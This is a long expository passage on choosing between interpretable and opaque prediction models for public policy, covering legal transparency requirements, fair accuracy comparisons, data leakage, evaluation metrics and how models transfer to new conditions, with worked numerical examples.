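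The reasons American lenders give for refusing credit can be less useful to the applicant than the counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors. A bank could do this with an opaque model, but a list of several hundred inputs would not tell the customer which ones mattered.

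### Guidance for banks on model risk

Bank supervisors also care whether the bank itself understands its models. From 2011 the main American guidance on this was SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick notes that they also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

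The new guidance recommends first stating the model's purpose clearly, and it treats complexity as a source of risk. A bank might judge whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the guidance suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models, so it allows neural networks. The guidance also isn't a limit in the sense used here, because the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

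The guidance covers conventional neural networks but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, issued a separate framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks.

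### Opening a policy model to inspection

A government that uses a model to set policy may not owe any individual an explanation, but it must still be able to defend the analysis. The British government's guide to this is the Aqua Book, first published in 2015 and since revised. It resulted from a review of government models after a costly failure in 2012, when the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a rail franchise because it had found errors in its own modelling.

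The Aqua Book asks for analysis that others can repeat and that someone independent has checked. Analysts should record their assumptions, state how uncertain the results are, and test that the model works as designed and that the design suits the purpose. The amount of checking should be proportionate to the stakes.

A neural network can meet the Aqua Book's standards. For others to be able to repeat the analysis, analysts must keep the data, the code, and the network's random starting weights and fitted weights. Independent checking is harder, because a reviewer can check the signs of a logit's coefficients in a minute but can check a large network only by running it on many cases. Meeting the standards therefore takes more work with an opaque model, and the agency should count that work when it compares the models.

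Courts can require disclosure too. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) used a spreadsheet to decide which patients with Alzheimer's disease should receive certain drugs, and gave the drug company Eisai a copy that it could read but not run. In 2008 the English Court of Appeal held that a fair consultation required a working version, so that Eisai could see how changing the assumptions affected the results. A government that used a neural network could satisfy a similar ruling by releasing the code and weights, but critics would find it harder to know which assumptions to change.

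In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against the Dutch government over System Risk Indication (SyRI), a system that the government would not open to inspection. SyRI linked personal records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not balance that aim fairly against people's privacy.

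Lack of transparency was a major reason for that finding. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the court could not verify this without seeing the model. The legislation did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court was concerned that the system might discriminate, since the government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and nobody outside the government could check whether it did.

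SyRI may well have been as simple as the government claimed, but that did not help, because a secret decision tree is as hard to check as a secret neural network. Publishing the model might not have changed the ruling, since the court also objected to the amount of personal data involved and the weak safeguards. The judgment applies less directly to a ridership forecast, which does not single anyone out for investigation. But a city would find it harder to justify keeping such a forecast secret, because travellers have little to gain by gaming it.

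## Measuring the accuracy gap fairly

Once an agency has ruled out the models it cannot lawfully use, it can compare how well the others predict. The accuracy gap it finds will depend on both the models and how it runs the comparison. In *A systematic review of machine learning classification methodologies*, Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) examined 73 studies that used machine learning to predict how people travel. They found ten common weaknesses in method, five of which were likely to bias the estimates of model performance.

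### Equal effort and equal inputs

Analysts tend to work hardest on the model they know best. A machine learning researcher may try 50 network designs and compare the best one with a logit that has only linear terms. A choice modeller may refine a utility equation for weeks and then compare it with a network on default settings. Hillel (2018) lists failure to tune models as one of three common errors in this field.

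To compare the models fairly, the analyst spends a similar amount of time on each and uses the same validation data to choose both designs. That means trying different sizes and penalties for the network. The logit should get the same effort, which includes trying nonlinear terms, letting sensitivity to cost vary with income, and perhaps penalising large coefficients too.

Both models also need the same inputs. If only the network receives travellers' incomes, the gap partly measures how much income data improve the forecasts. The inputs should be available to the agency when it makes real forecasts.

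### Keeping each person's answers together

Data leakage happens when information about the test answers reaches a model during training. This happens easily with travel diaries, because people who drive to work usually drive home. If an analyst assigns trips to the training and test data at random, a commuter's morning drive may end up in one and the drive home in the other. A flexible model can identify the commuter from a combination of age, postcode and distance, and repeat the answer from the training data. It then scores well without having learned much that helps it predict new people's trips. A logit has too few coefficients to memorise individuals, so leakage raises its score far less.

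Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*, measured how often random splitting put matching trips in both the training and test data of three published studies. Up to 96% of test trips had a match in the training data, made by the same person or household and by the same mode. Two of the studies had reported large accuracy gaps. In one, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, got 87% of trips right and a logistic regression 64%. In the other, the figures were 91% and 56%. When Hillel kept each person's or household's trips together, the flexible models had only a slight advantage. Hillel also cites 13 machine learning studies that used complete travel diaries, all of which split the data trip by trip.

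Surveys of hypothetical choices can also leak information between the training and test data, because each respondent usually answers several questions. Desta (2025), in *Evaluating The Chances & Risks of Machine Learning in Predicting Mode Choice*, split such a survey at random and saw accuracy drop by more than 15% when the models were tested on people absent from the training data. Analysts can prevent this leak by assigning each person's answers together to either the training or the test data. If members of a household travel together, analysts should assign whole households.

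This rule fits an agency forecasting the behaviour of a whole population. But a travel app that predicts its existing users' next journeys can reasonably train on their past journeys and test on their later ones.

### Repeating the split

When models are compared on only one train-test split, chance can determine which scores higher. Suppose a model correctly predicts 69% of 1,800 survey answers in the test set. If the answers were all independent, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points. But if 200 people each gave nine similar answers, the test set would contain little more information than 200 independent answers, and the standard error could approach 3.3 points.

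The analyst should repeat the whole comparison on several random splits, starting the network from different random weights, and report the gap each time. Both models are tested on the same people in each split, so the gap usually varies less than either model's score. The analyst can also redraw the sample many times and see how much the result changes. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) does this 1,000 times and redraws whole subjects, which accounts for the similarity between one person's answers.

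### Four measures of accuracy

Share correct is the proportion of people who chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how high that probability was, so a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

Log loss, the logarithmic penalty described earlier, does use the probabilities. The analyst averages it over all N people:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the chosen option)

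Lower is better, and a model that gives a chosen option a probability of zero has an infinite loss.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of taking the bus do take it.

The error in predicted market shares is the difference between each option's predicted and actual share. Analysts normally calculate an option's predicted share from the sum of everyone's probabilities of choosing it. Some instead count the people for whom it is the most probable option, which can give a very different answer.

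In this invented example, the test data contain 50 suburban residents, of whom 10 take the bus and 40 drive, and 50 central residents, of whom 30 take the bus and 20 drive. The logit gives suburban residents a 30% chance of taking the bus and central residents 48%. The network gives them 5% and 95%.

| Measure | Logit | Network | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 60% | 70% | Network |
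| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.93 | Logit |
| Calibration: suburbs (actual 20%) | 30% | 5% | Logit |
| Calibration: centre (actual 60%) | 48% | 95% | Logit |
| Bus share from probabilities (actual 40%) | 39% | 50% | Logit |
| Bus share from most probable options (actual 40%) | 0% | 50% | Network |

The network has the higher share correct because its probabilities for central residents fall on the right side of one half. But it is far too confident, and a city that ordered buses based on its probabilities would expect 50 passengers and get 40. The logit never predicts the bus as anyone's most probable option, but its probabilities add up to almost exactly the right number of passengers.

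A council that needs total ridership should choose by the error in predicted shares, and one that will use the probabilities in further calculations should look at log loss and calibration. The percentage of correct predictions suits cases where staff must act on a single guess about each person. An overconfident network can often be improved easily by making its probabilities less extreme, with validation data used to decide by how much. A fair comparison would include this adjustment before concluding that the logit is better.

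### The benchmark of 2021

In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) tested 105 models from 12 families on surveys from the United States, London and Singapore, with samples of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. With five folds per test, they ran 6,970 experiments in all. Neural networks were the most accurate family, with an average of 57.8% of predictions correct. Discrete choice models ranked seventh at 54.4%, 3 to 4 percentage points behind the top families.

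These are averages over good and bad designs in each family. An agency would use the best design it could find, and the gap between the best designs was larger. LogitBoost, which combines many tiny decision trees, beat the multinomial logit by about 6 to 8 points at predicting travel mode in each of the three surveys.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they put less effort into the choice models. They used standard specifications without refining them for each survey, and their software had no easy way to penalise large coefficients. Across the three surveys, a linear logistic regression with such a penalty predicted 59.2% of travel modes correctly, compared with 59.3% for the best neural network and 56.6% for the multinomial logit. Fitting a linear model the way machine learning researchers do therefore removed nearly all of the networks' advantage over the logit.

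Leakage may also have helped the flexible models. Wang and colleagues drew trips at random from the surveys and don't mention grouping them by person. In Hillel's figures for much of the same London data, more than half of the trips had a return trip by the same person using the same mode.

### Recent comparisons

*Understanding Commuter Mode Choice in Rome* (Afsari, Varghese and colleagues, 2026) compared a logit model with a neural network on 1,688 employees of 30 companies, who commuted by car, motorcycle, public transport, bicycle or on foot. Both models had the same variables, preparation and testing. The logit's balanced accuracy was 69.2% and the network's was 71.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of commuters classified correctly in each mode, so the few cyclists count as much as the many drivers.

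An earlier version of the study, by Afsari, Varghese and colleagues in *Promoting Sustainable Mobility*, reports the ordinary share of correct predictions for the same survey, using a somewhat different network. The logit scored 83.7% and the network 86.6%. Changing the measure moved both scores by about 15 points, but the gap between them stayed just under three points.

Afsari and colleagues tested whether the network's advantage could be due to chance, using the models' precision in each of the five folds. The p-value was 0.108, or 0.074 in the earlier version, so they concluded that the difference was not statistically significant. But a test on five pairs of numbers can easily miss a real gap of this size. The network is probably a little better on this survey, and more splits would show more clearly by how much.

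Both scores are probably too high for planning. The inputs included the reasons people gave for their choice, such as comfort or having no alternative, and these partly reveal what the choice was. A city forecasting the behaviour of all its commuters would not have this information.

The July 2026 study *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* simulated people making complex choices using five different decision rules, and no model was best for all five. With plenty of training data, a Gaussian process (a very flexible statistical method) did best on two rules and a neural network on one. A generalised additive model did best on the other two. It adds up a separate curve for each attribute, which people can plot and read.

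The study then used a real survey in which 822 people each made 16 choices between two energy policies. It fitted a separate model for each person on ten of their choices and tested it on the other six. Both the network and the logit most often predicted five or six of the six correctly. On the study's main measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the network scored 13.4 and the logit 17.5, where lower is better. BIC combines the same logarithms as log loss with a penalty for the number of parameters. Here the penalty depended on the number of attributes, which was the same for every model, so the network received no extra penalty for its many weights.

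For 642 of the 822 people, the logit had no BIC because it had given at least one choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This can happen with four attributes and only ten choices, because some set of coefficients often explains all ten choices perfectly and the fitting procedure then keeps increasing the coefficients. A penalty on large coefficients would have prevented this. The logit's average of 17.5 apparently describes only the other 180 people, so it is weak evidence that the network was better. The additive model that had done well in the simulations came last on this survey, with 20.1.

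In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (November 2026) tested language models on a well-known Swiss survey that asked people to choose between train, car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. The language models received no training on the survey and picked an option after reading a description of each traveller and trip. The comparison model was a very simple logit, with a constant for each of two options and one coefficient each for time, cost and the interval between departures. Zhang and colleagues fitted the logit to some respondents and tested every model on 199 others, who had made 1,791 choices.

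| Model | Share correct | Macro-F1 | Reported share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted logit | 68.8% | 0.462 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best chat model tested | 63.5% | 0.497 | 0.094 |
| Always guessing Swissmetro | 58.6% | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Jev, a model built to pick from fixed options | 54.6% | 0.400 | 0.159 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model of the same kind | 51.4% | 0.415 | 0.160 |

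The guessing row shows that always answering "Swissmetro" would have beaten both of the models built to pick from fixed options. On macro-F1, which gives each option equal weight and penalises both missed and false predictions, DeepSeek beat the logit. Both fixed-option models rose sharply, to about 64%, when Zhang and colleagues asked which option was best for the traveller instead of which one the traveller chose. Under the original wording, changing the order of the options moved Jev's score by up to 17.5 points.

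The test leaves out the models that matter most for an agency's choice. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used cheap, fast language models, so the results do not show how well the strongest ones can do. The researchers also did not fit a neural network or any other flexible model to the travel choices. The experiment shows that a five-parameter logit with training data can beat a low-cost language model that has none, but it does not measure the accuracy gap between a logit and a fitted neural network.

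The logit's reported share error of 0.004 should also be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues calculate share error by counting each traveller's most probable option and averaging the absolute errors in the three options' shares. This formula gives exactly the 0.276 reported for always guessing Swissmetro. A score of 0.004 would require the logit's count for every option to be within about 12 travellers of the true number. With counts that close and 68.8% accuracy, its macro-F1 would be at least about 0.466, but the reported figure is 0.462.

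Zhang and colleagues probably averaged the logit's probabilities instead. A logit with these constants automatically reproduces the market shares in its training data, so a tiny error on similar people would be unsurprising. But if the chat models' shares came from counting their answers, the 0.004 and the 0.094 measure different things. The choice of method can matter a lot. In the invented example above, the logit's error was 1 point by one method and 40 by the other.

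### How much of the achievable accuracy a model reaches

A gap of seven points could mean that a logit misses almost everything there is to learn or only a small part of it. Economists use a measure called completeness to tell these cases apart. Liang gives the formula:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as always guessing the most common option. A model no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as the inputs allow scores 1.

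In the benchmark's London results for travel mode, always guessing "drive" would be wrong 55.9% of the time, while the logit was wrong 30.8% of the time and LogitBoost 23.4%. If we treat LogitBoost's error rate as the lowest achievable, the logit's completeness is (55.9 − 30.8) / (55.9 − 23.4) = 0.77.

| Survey | Commonest mode | Logit correct | LogitBoost correct | Gap in points | Logit's completeness |
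|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 44.1% | 69.2% | 76.6% | 7.4 | 0.77 |
| Singapore | 44.7% | 52.6% | 58.3% | 5.7 | 0.58 |
| United States | 45.3% | 46.6% | 54.4% | 7.9 | 0.14 |

The logit was useful in London but barely better than guessing in the United States, even though the accuracy gaps look similar. The American task was unusual because it treated cars, SUVs and vans as separate modes of travel. If leakage inflated LogitBoost's scores, the logit's true completeness is higher than these figures.

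In laboratory experiments, researchers can estimate the best achievable error more directly. They ask many people the same question and record the best single prediction for each question in a lookup table. No rule that uses only the question can do better. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) shows that this works when there are many answers to each question. Travel surveys rarely contain two identical trips, so an analyst has to estimate the limit with a well-tuned flexible model, whose error may be higher than the best achievable.

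Sometimes even the best possible predictions are poor. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) examined how well the next flip could be predicted when people made up sequences of coin flips. A constant forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, and the lookup table reduced this only to 0.2439. The leading behavioural models achieved up to 13% of that reduction.

If an agency's logit is nearly complete, the agency would do better to collect new information, such as whether travellers have children to drop off, than to refine the equation.

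### Why many models fit about equally well

Most records of human choices are noisy tables, with one row per choice and columns such as age, cost and travel time. Suppose 60 of every 100 commuters with identical values in these columns drive and 40 take the bus. No model that uses only these columns can predict more than 60% of their choices correctly. Every model that gives driving a probability above 50% gets exactly 60% right, whether that probability is 51% or 99%. Log loss would distinguish these two predictions, but noise can still hide small differences between models unless the test sample is very large.

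The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the lowest log loss is 0.60 and the tolerance is 0.01, the set contains all models with a loss of 0.61 or less. A larger set is more likely to contain a model simple enough to read. Analysts still have to search for one, and on some problems none exists.

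Models with similar accuracy can predict very different responses to the same policy. In the Rome study, the elasticity of car use with respect to driving cost was −0.85 in the logit and +0.04 in the network. If driving became 10% more expensive, the logit would predict about 8.5% fewer car commuters and the network slightly more. The network was more sensitive to driving time, with an elasticity of −0.46 compared with −0.03 for the logit. Accuracy on existing commuters cannot show which model is right, so an agency also has to test how the models behave when conditions change.

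The most extensive evidence on tabular data comes from Sofie Goethals and co-authors, who compared models on 90 data sets with two possible outcomes. They limited each interpretable model to seven elements, such as rules or coefficients. The opaque models included neural networks and random forests. On most data sets the accuracy gap was small, on a few it was very large, and on a few others the interpretable model was clearly better.

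INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular account of this research, reports that for almost 70% of the data sets, an interpretable model could be used without losing accuracy. But the research paper reports that the best opaque model did better on 68.9% of them. Both statements can be true only if "without losing accuracy" includes small losses.

The paper's figure probably exaggerates the opaque models' advantage. The researchers picked the best model of each type by its score on the test data, and they tested more opaque models than interpretable ones, so the opaque models had more chances to score well by luck. The limit of seven elements for interpretable models is also strict. It would exclude a transport logit with 20 coefficients, which a trained analyst can read.

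### Where the gap is large

INSEAD Knowledge lists images, audio and video as data for which opaque models may be superior, and sometimes the only feasible option. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a cyclist. A model has to combine thousands of pixels into shapes first, and nobody knows how to write a short equation that does this well. The same is true of text, where the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A city that wants to count cyclists in camera footage or sort written complaints should expect a neural network to be much more accurate than an interpretable model.

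Large gaps also occur in some tables of human choices. Liang describes an experiment in which people repeatedly played a game whose best strategy was complicated. An established economic model of learning was only about 30% complete compared with machine learning. The researchers found that players grouped their actions into two classes and avoided repeating a class. Adding this habit to the economic model made it predict as well as the best algorithm.

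Very large samples also favour networks, as they did with the simulated travellers. In the 2021 benchmark, a network with five layers of 200 units got 51.4% right with samples of 1,000 records, while the multinomial logit got 52.7%. With 100,000 records, the network reached 62.6% and the logit only 55.8%. Some of this improvement may come from leakage, since a larger random sample of trips contains more trips by the same people. But the logit had almost stopped improving by 10,000 records, so an agency with a very large data set has more reason to try a network.

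## Testing the models under the conditions a policy would create

In Rome, the logit model and the neural network were almost equally accurate, but only one predicted that more expensive driving would reduce car use. Testing them on more commuters from the same survey could not show which prediction was right, because those commuters all faced the prices in place at the time.

A model's score on held-out records is a guide to its future performance only while conditions stay the same, and a policy changes them. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A policy changes people's incentives, so patterns in their past behaviour may not hold once it takes effect. The critique applies to a logit model as much as to a neural network.

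A policy may set a fare that nobody has recorded, such as $5, which requires the model to extrapolate. It may also intervene at familiar prices, as when a city sets one fare for routes whose fares used to rise with their popularity.

### Where the data stop

If nobody in the training data paid more than $2.50, two functions that agree up to that amount fit the data equally well, even if they differ at $5. The data therefore give no basis for choosing between them.

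In this invented example, a city has tried three fares and fits a logit model and a quadratic curve to the results.

| Fare | Actual riders per 1,000 | Logit | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 540 | 538 | 540 |
| $2.00 | 500 | 503 | 500 |
| $2.50 | 470 | 468 | 470 |
| $5.00 | unknown | 304 | 470 |

The curve fits all three points exactly, and the logit misses by up to three riders. But the curve reaches its lowest point at $3.75 and then rises, so it predicts as many riders at $5 as at $2.50, and nothing in the data rules this out.

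Other flexible models fail in different ways. A random forest predicts roughly the same for a $5 fare as for the highest fares in its training data. A typical neural network's predictions eventually follow a straight line as the fare rises, but the slope depends on the network's random starting weights as well as on the data.

Aboutaleb and colleagues explain that this happens because flexible methods usually assume only that similar inputs have similar outcomes. That is enough to predict demand at $2.60 from demand at $2.50, but it is unclear whether $5 is close enough for the assumption to help. Extrapolation therefore needs a restriction from theory, such as requiring that demand never rise with price.

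### How a tax appears to fill a hotel

A model can fail even when the policy keeps prices within the range of the data. The hotel example that Aboutaleb and colleagues use, which they credit to the economist Susan Athey, shows how this happens. The numbers here are invented. A hotel with 100 rooms records six typical nights:

| Season | Price | Rooms filled |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $90 | 52 |
| Low | $100 | 50 |
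| Low | $110 | 48 |
| High | $190 | 92 |
| High | $200 | 90 |
| High | $210 | 88 |

Within each season, the hotel fills two fewer rooms for every extra $10 it charges. If the city introduced a tax of $20 a night and the hotel passed it on in full, the hotel would fill four fewer rooms. The best straight line through these points predicts almost eight more filled rooms, because it rises by 0.38 rooms for each extra dollar.

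A neural network with price as its only input would do no better. It could fit the small dips within each season, but it would still show occupancy rising somewhere between $110 and $190. Both models would predict next year's occupancy well, because the hotel will raise its prices again in the high season. An agency that only wants to estimate occupancy from advertised prices could use either model.

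Adding the season as an input solves the problem here because the invented guests respond only to price and season. A real hotel also raises its prices for trade fairs and concerts, which the analyst may not have recorded. If the hotel charged a single price in each season, no model could separate the effects of price and season.

The line's slope is easy to read, and anyone who knows hotels would see that its sign is wrong. But being able to read a coefficient helps less when the error is smaller. If the seasons had differed less, the slope might have been −0.05. Probably nobody would notice that error, because the sign would be right even though the size would be a quarter of the true −0.2.

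Yun and colleagues found a similar problem with travel choices. Their model estimates how travellers' characteristics depend on one another, so when income changes, it can also adjust car ownership before recalculating the choices. It predicted existing choices about as well as an ordinary logit, but accounting for these linked changes altered its forecasts of how people would switch between modes. The new forecasts could still be wrong, because the model learned the dependencies from observational data too.

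### Moving a model to a new setting

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models predict in settings other than the one they were fitted to. It uses experiments that asked people for the certainty equivalent of lotteries with two possible prizes. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum a person would find just as good. For instance, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. The experiments came from 14 papers and provided 44 data sets, with each data set covering a different group of people. The data sets had about 2,750 answers on average, and the smallest had 72.

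They compared two economic theories with two opaque methods. Expected utility theory weights the value of each prize by its probability, and this version has one parameter, for attitude to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters and accounts for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. The opaque methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which relies most on the training lotteries that resemble the new one. The study did not include a neural network, so it is only indirect evidence about networks.

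Andrews and colleagues define three measures:

- Transfer error is a model's average error in a new setting after the analyst has fitted it elsewhere.
- Normalised transfer error divides this by the lowest error that any of the compared models achieves when fitted to the new setting's own data.
- Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the same model's error when fitted to the new setting's own data.

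Suppose a model's transfer error is $6. If the best model fitted in the new setting has an error of $3, the normalised transfer error is 2. If refitting the original model there would reduce its error to $4, the transfer deterioration is 1.5. An analyst can use the normalised transfer error to choose between models, and the transfer deterioration to judge how worthwhile it would be to collect new data.

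Within a single setting, the opaque methods were slightly more accurate than the two theories. Both methods had lower errors than the theories in 38 of the 44 data sets, but prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than the random forest's.

The researchers then fitted each model to one data set and tested it on another, for all 1,892 pairings. The ranges in this table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile across these pairings.

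| Model | Error within a setting (random forest = 1) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The models' transfer errors hardly differ at the lower end, where the new setting resembled the old one. At the upper end, the ranking found within a single setting reverses, and expected utility, which was the least accurate there, has the smallest normalised error. The 95th percentile of transfer error was about $16 for both theories and $31 for the random forest.

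The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairings, but seldom by much, and in the worst pairing its error was more than 32 times as large as prospect theory's. An agency that can tolerate an occasional large mistake has less reason to avoid the random forest. Its range narrowed considerably when the researchers fitted it to three data sets at once, although the theories kept their advantage.

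The opaque methods fell behind when the lotteries changed, rather than when only the people did. Andrews and colleagues repeated the comparison on just the 30 data sets that came from a single study in 30 countries. Of these, 29 used the same 27 lotteries, and the other used 23 of them. The ranges of transfer error were almost identical for all the models. Changing the people hurt every model about equally, so the opaque methods' failure can't be explained by their having learned the quirks of one group of people.

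In a simple example, Andrews and colleagues fit a decision tree and expected utility theory to one observation, a person who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Both models then predict the value of a second lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and which people value at $11. The decision tree predicts $3 again, because that is the only value it was fitted to. Expected utility theory uses the first valuation to estimate the person's attitude to risk, applies that estimate to the new prizes, and predicts a little under $11.

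The researchers also tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory in each pairing, using only descriptions of the lotteries and the sizes of the samples. Their predictions had about 70% less error than guessing the same value for every pairing. The random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of the three data sets in which the prizes never varied, compared with 1.4 times after training on one of the others.

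These results suggest that a city's choice of model should depend on whether the policy changes the people or the options they face. They give a city little reason to prefer a logit if it borrows a model from another city with similar fares and journeys, but good reason if it plans a fare far outside its records. Suppose the bus fare has been $2 for years. A logit with one cost coefficient for all modes can still estimate the effect of a new fare from differences in the cost of driving, because the coefficient gives a dollar the same weight however people spend it. A network without that constraint has nothing to connect driving costs with bus fares.

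### Car ownership and school grants

Transport planners face the same problem when they forecast car ownership many years ahead. In *Comparing and Contrasting Choice Model and Machine Learning Techniques*, Ali, Kalatian and Choudhury (2023) consider two hypotheses about models of vehicle ownership. One is that machine learning may do badly in contexts radically different from the training data, because it lacks a strong grounding in economic theory. The other is that the ranking of the models may depend on the measure of performance. An analyst should therefore use the same measure in the old and new contexts. Otherwise, a reversal in the ranking might come from the measure instead of the change in conditions.

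The risk is greatest where agencies must keep using old models. *Temporal Transferability of Vehicle Ownership Models in the Developing World* (Flavia and Choudhury, 2019) examines how well ownership models for Dhaka, Bangladesh, transfer from one period to another and whether a model's structure affects this. It also compares ways of updating old models. Updating needs less data than building a new model, so it can be a practical compromise for a city that can afford only a small new survey.

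For evidence about an actual policy, Liang cites *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018), a study of conditional cash transfers, which are grants to families who keep their children in school. The researchers imagined a planner in Morocco, before the country had tried such grants, who had results from a randomised trial in Mexico and data on Moroccan children whose families received no grant. They used four methods to recommend which Moroccan children should be eligible, then scored each method's recommendations against a real randomised trial in Morocco.

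The score accounts for cost. Gechter and colleagues valued an extra year of school at about $1,000, and the grant for a child of six or seven costs about $90 a year. If 98% of six-year-olds already attend school, then even a grant that brought in the other 2% would yield an average benefit of $20 per child, at a cost of $90. To score well, a method therefore had to find the children whom a grant would bring into school.

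| Method | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effects by age and sex in Mexico | Pay for 13% of children | Among the best two |
| Random forest fitted to the Mexican trial | Pay for more children | One point more enrolment than the first method, but not worth the cost |
| Flexible economic model fitted to Moroccan data | Based on exaggerated effects | Only slightly better than paying for everyone |
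| Economic model with fixed equations, fitted to Moroccan data | Pay for almost nobody | Among the best two |

The study's results are more mixed than Liang's summary, which says that structural economic models gave better recommendations than opaque methods. One structural model did well and the other did badly, while simple averages by age and sex, which involve hardly any theory, did as well as the better structural model. The two methods that failed were the more flexible ones. Gechter and colleagues think the random forest suffered from "contextual overfitting", meaning it found differences between children that were peculiar to the way Mexico ran its programme. They call the findings preliminary because the results come from one pair of countries out of the seven settings for which they had data.

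Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, found more favourable results for machine learning when comparing five algorithms, none of them a neural network, with an established structural model of the Mexican programme. All five had a lower average error than the structural model in forecasting school attendance across eight groups of children. Their largest error for any group was 6.7 percentage points, compared with the structural model's 8.4.

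The order reversed when Chen simulated families over many years. The structural model stayed within 10 points of actual attendance, while some of the algorithms were off by as much as 30. The simulation also had to predict incomes and pregnancies, and errors in those predictions accumulated from year to year.

Chen concludes that the Lucas critique had at most a very mild effect on forecasts for this policy. How much this helps a planner depends on the training data, because a model fitted to families who already receive a grant is not forecasting an untried policy. Chen's forecasts also stayed within rural Mexico, whereas Gechter and colleagues applied their models in another country. The two studies are compatible if flexible models do well with plenty of data from similar conditions and badly when conditions change.

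### When the theory is wrong

A theory that lets a model extrapolate can also make its forecasts wrong. In the fare example, suppose 400 of the 1,000 travellers have no car and no way to get to work except the bus. At least 400 people would then still take the bus at $5, so the logit's forecast of 304 would be much too low. The quadratic curve's forecast of 470 would be closer, even though the curve's shape makes no sense. A separate equation for people without cars would correct the logit, but an analyst couldn't tell from the three observed fares that it needs one.

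The lottery results may make theory-based models look more reliable than they generally are, because prospect theory draws on decades of research on just this kind of choice. An equation that an analyst wrote last month for a new bus service has no such research behind it, so its forecast for an untried fare deserves less trust.

A different challenge comes from models trained on so many situations that few new ones are completely unfamiliar. Centaur, presented in Nature in 2025, is a language model further trained on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. In principle, such a model might transfer better than one fitted to a single survey, just as the random forest improved when it was trained on three sets of lotteries.

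Critics dispute what Centaur's success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. According to this critique, Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data that did not come from humans.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur's performance on the two-step task, in which people make two linked choices and can either plan ahead or repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Centaur predicted people's choices with a log loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. When it performed the task itself, it also reproduced the human mixture of planning and repetition.

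A planner could manage without a mechanism if the forecasts held up under new policies, but it is harder to judge in advance whether they will without one. Success on a laboratory task is weak evidence that a model can predict how people will respond to a new fare. The low-cost language models in the Swiss travel survey performed worse than a five-parameter logit, though they lacked Centaur's training and were far from the strongest available. An agency could test a model like Centaur in the same way as any other, as long as the outcome to be forecast is more recent than the model's training data. Otherwise the model may repeat a published result.

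### Tests an analyst can run

An agency with surveys from several towns can fit each model in one town and test it in another, for every pair of towns. It should look at the largest errors as well as the average, since the lottery models differed most in their worst cases. Six towns give 30 pairs, counting each direction separately, but this is less evidence than it seems. If a seventh town is effectively a random draw from the same population of towns, Andrews and colleagues' formula guarantees only a 71% probability, (6 − 1) / (6 + 1), that a model fitted in one of the six will have an error there no larger than the worst of the 30.

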